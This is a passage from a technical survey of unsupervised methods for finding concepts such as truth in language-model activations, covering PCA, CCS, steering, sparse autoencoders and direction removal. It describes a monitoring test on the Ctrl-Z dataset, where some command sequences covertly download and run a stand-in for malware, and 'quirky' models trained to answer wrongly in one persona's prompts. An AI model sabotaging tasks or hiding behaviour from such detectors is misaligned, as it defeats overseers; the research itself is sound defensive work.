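Labels for both concepts make it possible to measure how much each one contributes to the variance. For each concept, one can compute δ, the difference between its two class averages, using texts in which the other concept is equally common in both classes and so cancels out. A concept whose two classes are equally large contributes |δ|²/4 to the variance. For contrast pairs, the same calculation applies to the differences within the pairs. A larger |δ| for political leaning than for factual correctness in these differences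 would independently support the salience explanation, and a smaller one would count against it.

The same number also predicts how a supervised probe will behave when it can't tell two concepts apart. Suppose that the training texts are all either true and cheerful or false and gloomy. The difference of means is then δ_T + δ_S, where T stands for truth and S for sentiment. By the same calculation as for negated statements, texts that are true but gloomy have an average score, measured from the centre, of

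½(|δ_T|² − |δ_S|²).

In the earlier invented example, |δ_T| is 4 and |δ_S| is 6, so the formula gives ½(16 − 36) = −10, and the probe classifies the text as false because it is gloomy. The formula holds even if the two vectors aren't perpendicular.

We can call |δ|² a concept's strength and use it to predict which of two concepts will win, even if nobody has tested them against each other. The predicted order must be consistent, so if leaning beats accuracy and accuracy beats writing style, leaning must also beat style. If style beat leaning in an experiment, that would show that something besides |δ| matters. Even if the predictions were perfect for difference-of-means probes, they might still fail for PCA, which also responds to variance within the classes.

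Random directions give a rougher measure. Averaged over all directions w in a d-dimensional space, the squared separation (wᵀδ)² is |δ|²/d and the within-class variance is tr(S)/d, where S is now the within-class covariance matrix and tr(S) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The ratio of these averages is |δ|²/tr(S), so a concept with a large δ shows up along many random directions. One can score the same directions against both sets of labels.

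### Ensembles and easy labels

A method that uses many components might still recover truth if it ranks second or fourth among them, as it did for some of Schouten and Bloem's datasets. Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of combining components.

One way uses labels from the easy task to give each component a weight that grows exponentially with its AUROC on the number comparisons. A component with an AUROC of 0.9 receives about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. But in an ensemble of 128, if the other 127 components are all at 0.5, they still hold 70% of the total weight. Components with high variance also have larger scores, so they have more influence than their weights alone would give them. Rescaling all scores to equal variance did not help, and it made performance worse in the experiment with the professor.

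The other way needs labels only for the final sign. The researchers add the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. For random probes, this rule tends to lead back to the first principal component. If the activations are normally distributed with covariance Σ and the ensemble currently points along v, a random direction w agrees with it on more than half of the examples when wᵀΣv is positive. On average, the directions that pass this test point along Σv, so each addition pushes the ensemble from v towards Σv. Repeated multiplication by Σ is a standard way to compute the first principal component.

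The rule has a different weakness with principal components. Their scores are uncorrelated in the training data, so a new component's predictions will often match the ensemble's on close to half of the examples, which makes its sign almost random.

Ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR, where ensembles of random probes did not. The principal component ensembles did not help on Civil Comments, according to the researchers' summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). Combining CCS with easy labels didn't reliably solve the problem either. Since no method worked on both datasets, a researcher without labels for the difficult task wouldn't know which method to trust.

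### Training sets with almost one label

Unsupervised methods are more likely to find a competing concept when the target concept hardly varies. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA performed worse when all the solutions were correct but not when all were incorrect, although subtracting the averages should remove truth in both cases.

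The asymmetry may arise because the variance depends on which solutions the model classifies as correct rather than on their labels, though the study did not test this. Suppose the model classifies 30% of the incorrect solutions as correct, but only 5% of the correct ones as incorrect. If p is the fraction classified as correct, the variance of the classifications, p(1 − p), is 0.21 in a training set of incorrect solutions, close to the maximum of 0.25, but only about 0.05 in a set of correct solutions. One could test this explanation by measuring how often a supervised probe misclassifies each kind of solution.

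The researchers also used the Ctrl-Z dataset to test a case in which imbalance is likely in practice. It contains sequences of ten computer commands, written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the safe sequences, the model tries to complete an assigned task. In the malicious ones, it also tries to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the test set contained different tasks from the training sets.

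When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because its training data contained no command sequences. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, where CCS on a balanced set had reached 0.75. Training on an easy labelled task can therefore solve the imbalance problem, but only if the resulting direction also works on the difficult task.

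Canavan and colleagues report that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set, which they attribute to salient features such as answer length. A direction could also score fairly well on Ctrl-Z without representing danger, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would rank those 58% above every malicious sequence and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

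### Questions without a correct answer

A direction assigns a score to every text, including texts that are neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good truth direction should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to opinions. To measure this, the researchers computed

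relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions, P for those of the political opinions, and μ for an average. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two.

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
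| Half +1, half −1 | All 3 | 18% |

Every method that used no labels for the difficult task scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions. CCS failed because it had learned to separate mathematics from politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapped prompting classified the mathematics solutions well but, according to Canavan and colleagues, classified all the liberal opinions as correct, which resembles the middle row. The researchers concede that a mixture of arithmetic and politics is unrealistic and that the large gap between the two subjects caused some of the failures.

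### Models with two sets of answers

On LIAR, one can't be sure that the model has learned which statements are correct. Mallen and Belrose avoided this problem by training "quirky" models to answer questions correctly in Alice's prompts and to make errors that follow definite rules in Bob's. Every question therefore has both a correct label and a Bob label.

| Task | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept the result if its first digit is one too high |
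| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether it lies east of the prime meridian |
| Is this review positive? | Look for any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply another or contradict it? | Look for words such as "not" and "never" |

The researchers fine-tuned eight base models separately on twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models. They trained probes on the activations for Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same, so a probe could learn either one from the training data. In Bob's prompts, the two differ on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the correct answer, and an AUROC of 0 means it tracks Bob's answer.

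A logistic regression trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the difficult questions, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The correct answers therefore remain available in Bob's prompts, and if an unlabelled direction fails there, missing information is not the reason.

The researchers compared methods by the share of a performance gap that each one recovers. This gap is between a probe that has learned Bob's answers and one that has learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts. On difficult questions, the two probes have average AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, respectively. The table gives the recovered shares. "Easy" and "difficult" refer to the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset.

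| Method | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's difficult ones | Trained on all questions, tested on Bob's difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | – |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

PCA's 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, well below the supervised probe's 0.79. The PCA direction still matches the truth more closely than it matches Bob's answers.

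The layer matters more for the supervised probes. In middle layers, logistic regression usually continued to track the truth in Bob's prompts, but in later layers it sometimes switched to predicting what the model would say. The researchers therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe's margin over chance on the training distribution reaches at least 95% of its maximum. PCA and CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers at any layer. Their accuracy on Alice's easy questions also predicted their accuracy on Bob's difficult ones quite well, so a practitioner could test a direction on labelled questions and have some confidence in it on unlabelled ones. However, PCA and CCS were often inaccurate even on Alice's questions.

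The last column shows that training on all the questions made both methods worse, even though the researchers used correct labels from the whole mixture to choose the sign. Such training should be the main advantage of a method without labels. The researchers conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised" and are useful because they favour directions that hold across contexts.

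The larger training set adds both difficult questions and Bob's prompts, so it is unclear why more data hurts. Difficult questions could reduce the variance of truth if the model is less certain about them. Bob's prompts could separate the truth from the model's intended answer, which coincide for Alice. Two features separated in the same way when Vicidomini added negated statements to affirmative ones, and the leading direction followed the claim before negation.

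Prompt wording had an even larger effect. For Mistral 7B, the researchers compared a single template, a random mixture of ten or more templates, and a varied set. Each prompt in the varied set ends by asking whether the statement is factually correct. The table again gives recovered shares for Bob's difficult questions.

| Method | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, with a standard question |
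|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| PCA, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| PCA, trained on all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |

With mixed templates, the unlabelled directions recovered almost nothing, but the supervised probe's performance barely dropped, so the activations still contained the answer. A likely reason is that each template changes how the model represents the final answer, and these changes produce more variation in the activations than truth does. Adding the standard closing question restored PCA's performance, and PCA trained on all questions then did about as well as the supervised probe. This was the only wording for which the additional unlabelled data didn't make PCA worse. Someone who has no labels but can rewrite the prompts could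 easily add a common final question as a precaution, though the evidence for it here comes from a single model.

### A preference for the sun

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method on a concept that the model could not have guessed. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches over sets of labels rather than over directions, and it doesn't use activations. It gives a set of labels the score

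U = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. It is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can use to predict them. The score also includes a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same mathematics problem as true. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label could score well. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and usually rejects changes that lower the score.

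On GSM8K, a model fine-tuned on labels from this search reached 77% accuracy, compared with 78% for one fine-tuned on correct labels and 67% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 91%, 92% and 63%. But truth is easy to find in such datasets. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the datasets are roughly balanced and have no prevalent feature more salient than truth, and they came close to the same results with much simpler procedures. They also had trouble reproducing the search. In one attempt on comparisons of chatbot answers, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

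For the harder test, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the sun. They always labelled that poem as the preferred one, but the prompt was only a question about which poem is better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search did no better than guessing.

The researchers conclude that their method can't find concepts that aren't "salient" to the model. They use "salient" to describe a label's connection to the model's understanding of the task, not variance in the activations. These don't always coincide. The poems in every pair differ in whether they mention the sun, so the sun might well account for much of the variance between them even though it has nothing to do with their quality.

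The sun labels might also score well on mutual predictability. After a hundred examples in which the poem about the sun wins, a capable model would probably predict the next label correctly. Labels based on the model's own taste in poems would be predictable too, and nothing in the search favours the sun labels over them. The random starting labels probably wouldn't determine which set the search finds. On TruthfulQA, starting from labels that were all wrong reduced the final accuracy only moderately, because the search corrected them.

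Since the poems have only one set of labels, an accuracy of 50% doesn't show what the search found. It may have sorted the poems consistently by the model's representation of quality, or it may have found no pattern at all. Human readers' ratings of the same poems could help distinguish the two.

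## Tests across many machine-written concepts, and tests by intervention

Most of the studies so far covered one or two concepts that researchers already expected to find in a model's activations, so they don't show how often the first principal component would match a concept picked from a long list. Measuring that requires labelled texts on hundreds of concepts. Writing them by hand would be tedious, but a language model can produce them for less than a cent per concept.

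*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used such texts to compare about a dozen methods. It covers 500 concepts per layer, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models. Many of the concepts are narrow, such as error messages about file operations.

### How a language model writes the labelled texts

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes each positive text by responding to an instruction, such as a question about why some people prefer private schools, and incorporating the concept into its response. The Gemma model under study writes the negative texts by responding to other instructions, with no concept to include. Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. The test set adds harder negatives, in which GPT-4o mini uses a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might discuss a savings bank.

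This procedure accidentally introduces a competing concept. GPT-4o mini wrote every positive training text and Gemma wrote every negative one, so authorship perfectly predicts the training labels. The hard negatives reduce this problem because a detector of GPT-4o mini's style can't distinguish them from the positives. If half of the negatives in a test set were hard, such a detector would have an AUROC of 0.75.

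### Detection

The methods score every token, and the researchers combine these scores into one score per text. For PCA, they take the first principal component of the token activations in the positive texts alone. This can work only if those tokens vary more in how strongly they express the concept than in anything else, such as punctuation or part of speech.

Wu and colleagues also applied PCA to differences between activations, but they paired the tokens at random, and random pairs cancel nothing. If x and x′ are independent draws with covariance Σ, then

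Cov(x − x′) = Σ + Σ = 2Σ,

which has the same eigenvectors as Σ. The only real change is that the researchers rescaled every difference to length one, so a few very long vectors couldn't dominate. The result therefore can't tell us how PCA would do on contrast pairs.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are another way of finding directions without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a list of many thousands. Feature i has one vector for detection, eᵢ, and another for reconstruction, dᵢ:

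zᵢ = f(x · eᵢ + bᵢ), x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where f sets small values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of active features. Unlike principal components, the features can outnumber the dimensions and needn't be perpendicular.

The benchmark takes its concepts from descriptions that a language model had already written for each feature in the SAEs for Gemma, so every concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it. The researchers tested that feature and also whichever feature best separated the labelled training texts. The table gives averages over the four layers. The steering score, explained below, runs from 0 to 2.

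| Method | Use of labels | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Full | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Supervised probe | Full | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | To choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | Full | 0.914 | – |
| PCA on random pairs | None | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
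| PCA | To select positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA does better than chance but is far from a substitute for labels. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.559 to 0.714 across the four layers and was lower in the larger model. An average of 0.652 is compatible with very different results for individual concepts. For example, the component would have that average if it scored 0.95 on about a third of the concepts and 0.5 on the rest.

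The paper describes no step for choosing the component's sign, which complicates this estimate. If every component scored 0.8 with the right sign but a quarter were reversed and so scored 0.2, the average would be 0.65. So the benchmark may underestimate how often the first component lines up with the concept, though not how useful that component is to someone without labels.

Adding the negative texts to PCA made no significant difference, which suggests that neither the concept nor the authorship dominates the variation between tokens. The concepts weren't hard to detect, since word counts alone reached 0.914. When only about 1% of the test texts were positive, both forms of PCA performed much worse.

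For SAEs, the features seem to be better than their descriptions. Using 144 labelled texts to choose the feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the list of features usually contained a good direction for the concept. This supports the idea that a few labels are enough to find the right candidate in a list made without labels, even when the list has thousands of entries.

### Steering

*Steering* a model means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it generates text. Wu and colleagues steered the model on ten ordinary instructions per concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and evaluated it on the other half. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2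 and 1 give 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, even if the other two ratings are high.

None of the directions in the table steers well. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, nearly four times the score for the difference of means. PCA scored less than half as much as the difference of means, and it beat the SAE feature for the same concept in only 43% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Im and Li's plots for corrigibility had already favoured the average difference over PCA, but that was because of the order within their pairs.

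The supervised probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but it steered slightly worse than PCA. Using labels to choose the SAE feature also improved detection without improving steering. A direction's accuracy as a classifier is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding it to the activations.

### Disputes over sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs because the features had poor descriptions. They replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matches the tag "baseball", for example, if it is active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few tokens in other posts. They also scored features for their likely effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches.

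With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B at several sites came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. Steering remained below prompting. Removing the score for likely effects changed little, so a feature that tracked a tag usually also influenced the output.

The two studies answer somewhat different questions. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and used the feature that was supposed to represent it. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good feature. These concepts were also simpler, since prompting worked better on them too. Their result shows that some SAE features work well for intervention, but there may not be one for a particular concept that someone needs. It is also not a reason to rank PCA higher.

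*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that a feature may respond to particular tokens that accompany a concept. The study inserted such tokens into text without reasoning and measured the features that had seemed to represent reasoning in Gemma-3-12B. Their mean activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, even though the study used the most effective insertion for each feature. The tokens therefore explain much of the response on average, but perhaps not all of it.

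### Why a good classifier can be a poor lever

In a two-dimensional example, true texts and false texts each form a long, narrow cloud of dots. Both clouds stretch diagonally from the bottom left to the top right, because the texts also vary in a second feature, independent of truth, that the model represents along this diagonal. The centre of the true cloud lies four units to the right of that of the false cloud, so the truth direction is horizontal and is not perpendicular to the second feature's direction.

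Moving a typical false text four units to the right, which is the difference of means, turns it into a typical true one. A line along the narrow gap between the clouds separates the true texts from the false ones, so the best direction for classification points across that gap, down and to the right. The first principal component runs along the clouds.

In the table, each cloud has a variance of 25 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Each shift is just long enough to raise the false texts' average score along the given direction to that of the true texts. The last two columns split the shift into a step along truth's direction and a step along the second feature's direction.

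| Direction | Accuracy on truth | Change in truth | Change in the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 71% | 4.0 | 0 |
| LDA | 93% | 4.2 | −2.8 |
| First principal component | 62% | 0.4 | 2.8 |

LDA, the best linear classifier here, changes truth by the right amount but also changes the second feature. This may be harmless if the second feature doesn't affect how the model's later layers use truth. However, a layer that responded only to horizontal position would respond to a change of 2.2 instead of 4. If φ is the angle between a direction and the difference of the class means, a shift of this length covers a fraction cos²φ of the distance between those means, which is a quarter at 60 degrees.

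Marks and Tegmark use a similar drawing to explain why logistic regression can miss a feature's direction even when no other feature is correlated with it. SAEs allow for the same problem by having separate vectors for detection and reconstruction, and people normally steer with the reconstruction vector.

Correlated features can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example where true texts were mostly cheerful, the difference of means was (4, 3), so adding it would have made texts more cheerful as well as truer. LDA's direction lay almost entirely along the truth axis. The difference of means is therefore the better direction to add when the second feature is balanced across the two classes, but a dataset's builder can balance only the features they have thought of.

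### Comparing truth directions by their effect

Marks and Tegmark tested this difference in Llama 2. They gave the model two Spanish translations, each marked as true or false, and then a third to judge. While the model processed the third, they added a truth direction to the activations near the end of the statement if it was false, or subtracted the direction if it was true. They did this at the positions and layers where swapping activations had earlier changed the model's answer. The directions came from statements on other topics, mostly cities and number comparisons.

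They measured how far the shift moved the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises it to 0.5 for the false ones, the effect is

(0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.79.

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. The table shows the effects for two of the training sets in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

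| Training texts | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
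| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

All three methods classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model, shifts along the difference of means had much larger effects. Part of the gap may come from the length of the shifts. The researchers set each length as in the example with the two clouds, so shifts were shorter along directions at a wide angle to the difference of means. In the larger model, the methods differed much less when used to make the model treat true statements as false. The comparison did not include PCA.

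The last two rows show why a large effect doesn't establish which concept a direction represents. These directions come from texts that state no facts, and they classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance. Yet the difference of means between likely and unlikely text moved the model's answers substantially. True translations tend to be likely text, which might explain this, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among their open questions. They also found that adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved classification of the translations but weakened the effect of the resulting directions in the smaller model.

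### Reading vectors

*Representation Engineering* uses PCA in a more controlled way. To find a direction for a concept, it puts each text into a question template about how much of the concept the text contains, ending just before the answer. It records the activation at the last token, takes the difference between the activations of paired texts, and calls the first principal component of these differences a *reading vector*. Typically, 5 to 128 texts are enough.

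For a behaviour such as honesty, the method runs the same instruction with two opposing prompts and flips the sign of every other difference, as the study of slow and fast reasoning did. The question in the template or the opposing prompts create variation in the target concept, much as the common closing question did for Mallen and Belrose. PCA in AxBench used ordinary tokens from the responses, with nothing added to create that variation, so its low scores don't refute the claims for reading vectors.

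The researchers tested reading vectors for truth on a version of TruthfulQA where the model must pick the one true answer from several. Averaged over three Llama 2 chat models, the most probable answer was correct 32.3% of the time. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised accuracy to 47.2%. Reading vectors reached 56.8% to 60.7%, depending on which of three small sets of examples was used to find the direction.

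The paper describes the extraction as unsupervised, but labelled examples determined the sign of the direction and the layer. One of the three sets had five examples to find the direction and five more to choose the sign and layer. With that many labels, one could also have computed a difference of means, which would be a useful comparison.

The paper acknowledges that high accuracy on TruthfulQA is evidence only of correlation. It recommends three further kinds of test: adding the direction and observing the behaviour, removing it to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after removing the whole concept to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. Most of the paper's experiments, including the one on utility described earlier, are of the first kind.

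A reading vector shifts activations in the same direction for every input, so the paper also tests *contrast vectors*, which are computed separately for each input. A contrast vector is the difference between the input's activations under two opposing prompts. Contrast vectors steered considerably better, but they require extra computation for every input.

### Removing a direction

To remove a unit direction w from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

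x′ = x − (w · x)w.

If the model's behaviour stays the same after we remove a direction, the model may still use the concept, because the removal may have left information about it behind. In the example of the two clouds, removing the difference of means gives the clouds the same centre, and no linear classifier can beat chance. Removing LDA's direction leaves the centres 2.7 units apart, and a classifier can still reach 61% accuracy. After we remove the first principal component, a classifier can still identify truth with 88% accuracy, because that component consisted mostly of the second feature.

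Behaviour can therefore survive the removal of a direction because the direction was only a good classifier, or only a correlate, and the model represented most of the concept elsewhere. In a real model, the same concept may also be present at other tokens or in other layers, and later layers may recompute it from what remains. If the task only requires choosing the better supported of two answers, a much smaller difference between the classes may be enough to produce the same output.

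An unchanged output thus shows that the model didn't need that direction at that place for that task. The intact model may still use the direction, with another source of information available as a backup. An unchanged output is also compatible with a successful steering test, because a large enough push along a direction can change the output even if the normal variation along it is too small to matter.

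A changed output is also ambiguous, especially for PCA. The first principal component has the largest variance, so removing it alters the centred activations more than removing any other single direction would. The model might fail because its activations no longer resemble those it was trained on. Removing an unrelated direction with similar variance, as a control, would help to rule this out. So would replacing each score along w with the average score instead of zero, since the formula above also deletes whatever all texts have in common along w.

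### One instruction in front of every input

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, propose to create the wanted variation with a single instruction. For each input p, they record the activation m(p) at the last token of the final layer. Then they put the same instruction Q in front, such as a question about whether the object can be found in the desert, and record the activation again. The feature is the change,

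Δ(p) = m(Q followed by p) − m(p).

Tests of the method mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Gemma-2-9B. One test used the names of 80 objects as inputs (20 from the desert, 20 from the ocean and 40 neutral). Another used about 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets, each with an instruction to decide whether the prompt was malicious. The labels were the model's own yes/no answers, so nobody had to annotate anything.

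For the desert question, a logistic regression on Gemma's original activations predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.861, and one on the changes reached 0.959. For malicious prompts, the AUROC rose at best from 0.615 to 0.657, using the activations with the instruction in place. In each case the researchers report the best of eight quantities, which favours the method somewhat. Where the model's answer differed from the dataset's label, the classifier agreed with the model about 70% of the time. The researchers intended this, but it means the method reproduces the model's mistakes.

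They then tried steering with two directions. The first is the average change over all inputs, which needs no labels. The second is the difference between the average change for inputs the model answered "yes" and the average change for those it answered "no". They asked the model about 12 neutral objects, such as a piano, and counted how many answers switched from "no" to "yes". Steering with the average change switched at most two answers, while steering with the difference between the class averages switched 11 or 12 for the desert and ocean questions.

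The average change fails because it contains what the instruction does to every input, such as preparing the model to give a one-word answer, and this is the same for camels and pianos. The variation around the average distinguishes them, and that variation is large. When the researchers added the average change to the objects' original activations, the result was still 59% to 83% as far from the activations with the instruction as the originals had been.

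The success of the second direction is less impressive than the counts suggest. The direction comes from comparing "yes" answers with "no" answers, and the intervention takes place in the final layer, immediately before the model chooses its answer, so the direction may partly encode the word "yes". On Llama, most answers switched only when the added vector was as long as the activation. The desert and ocean directions had a cosine of 0.43 in Llama and 0.36 in Gemma, so they share a component but are not just one "yes" direction. Adding the desert direction while asking the ocean question would show how much the shared component affects the answer.

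The direction for malicious prompts switched none of the neutral prompts, and steering had little effect on longer responses. In a separate experiment, LeVi and colleagues compared such activations to predict which of six datasets would most improve a classifier of malicious prompts. The best combination that could be applied to every trial was right in 62% of 50 trials, compared with 17% for guessing, but the researchers had used the same trials to select it.

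The paper builds its directions from averages, but its method of creating variation would also suit PCA. Centring the changes would remove their average, and the first principal component of what remains might separate desert objects from the rest without using the model's answers. That component could equally track the length or familiarity of the objects' names, if the instruction's effect depends more on those.
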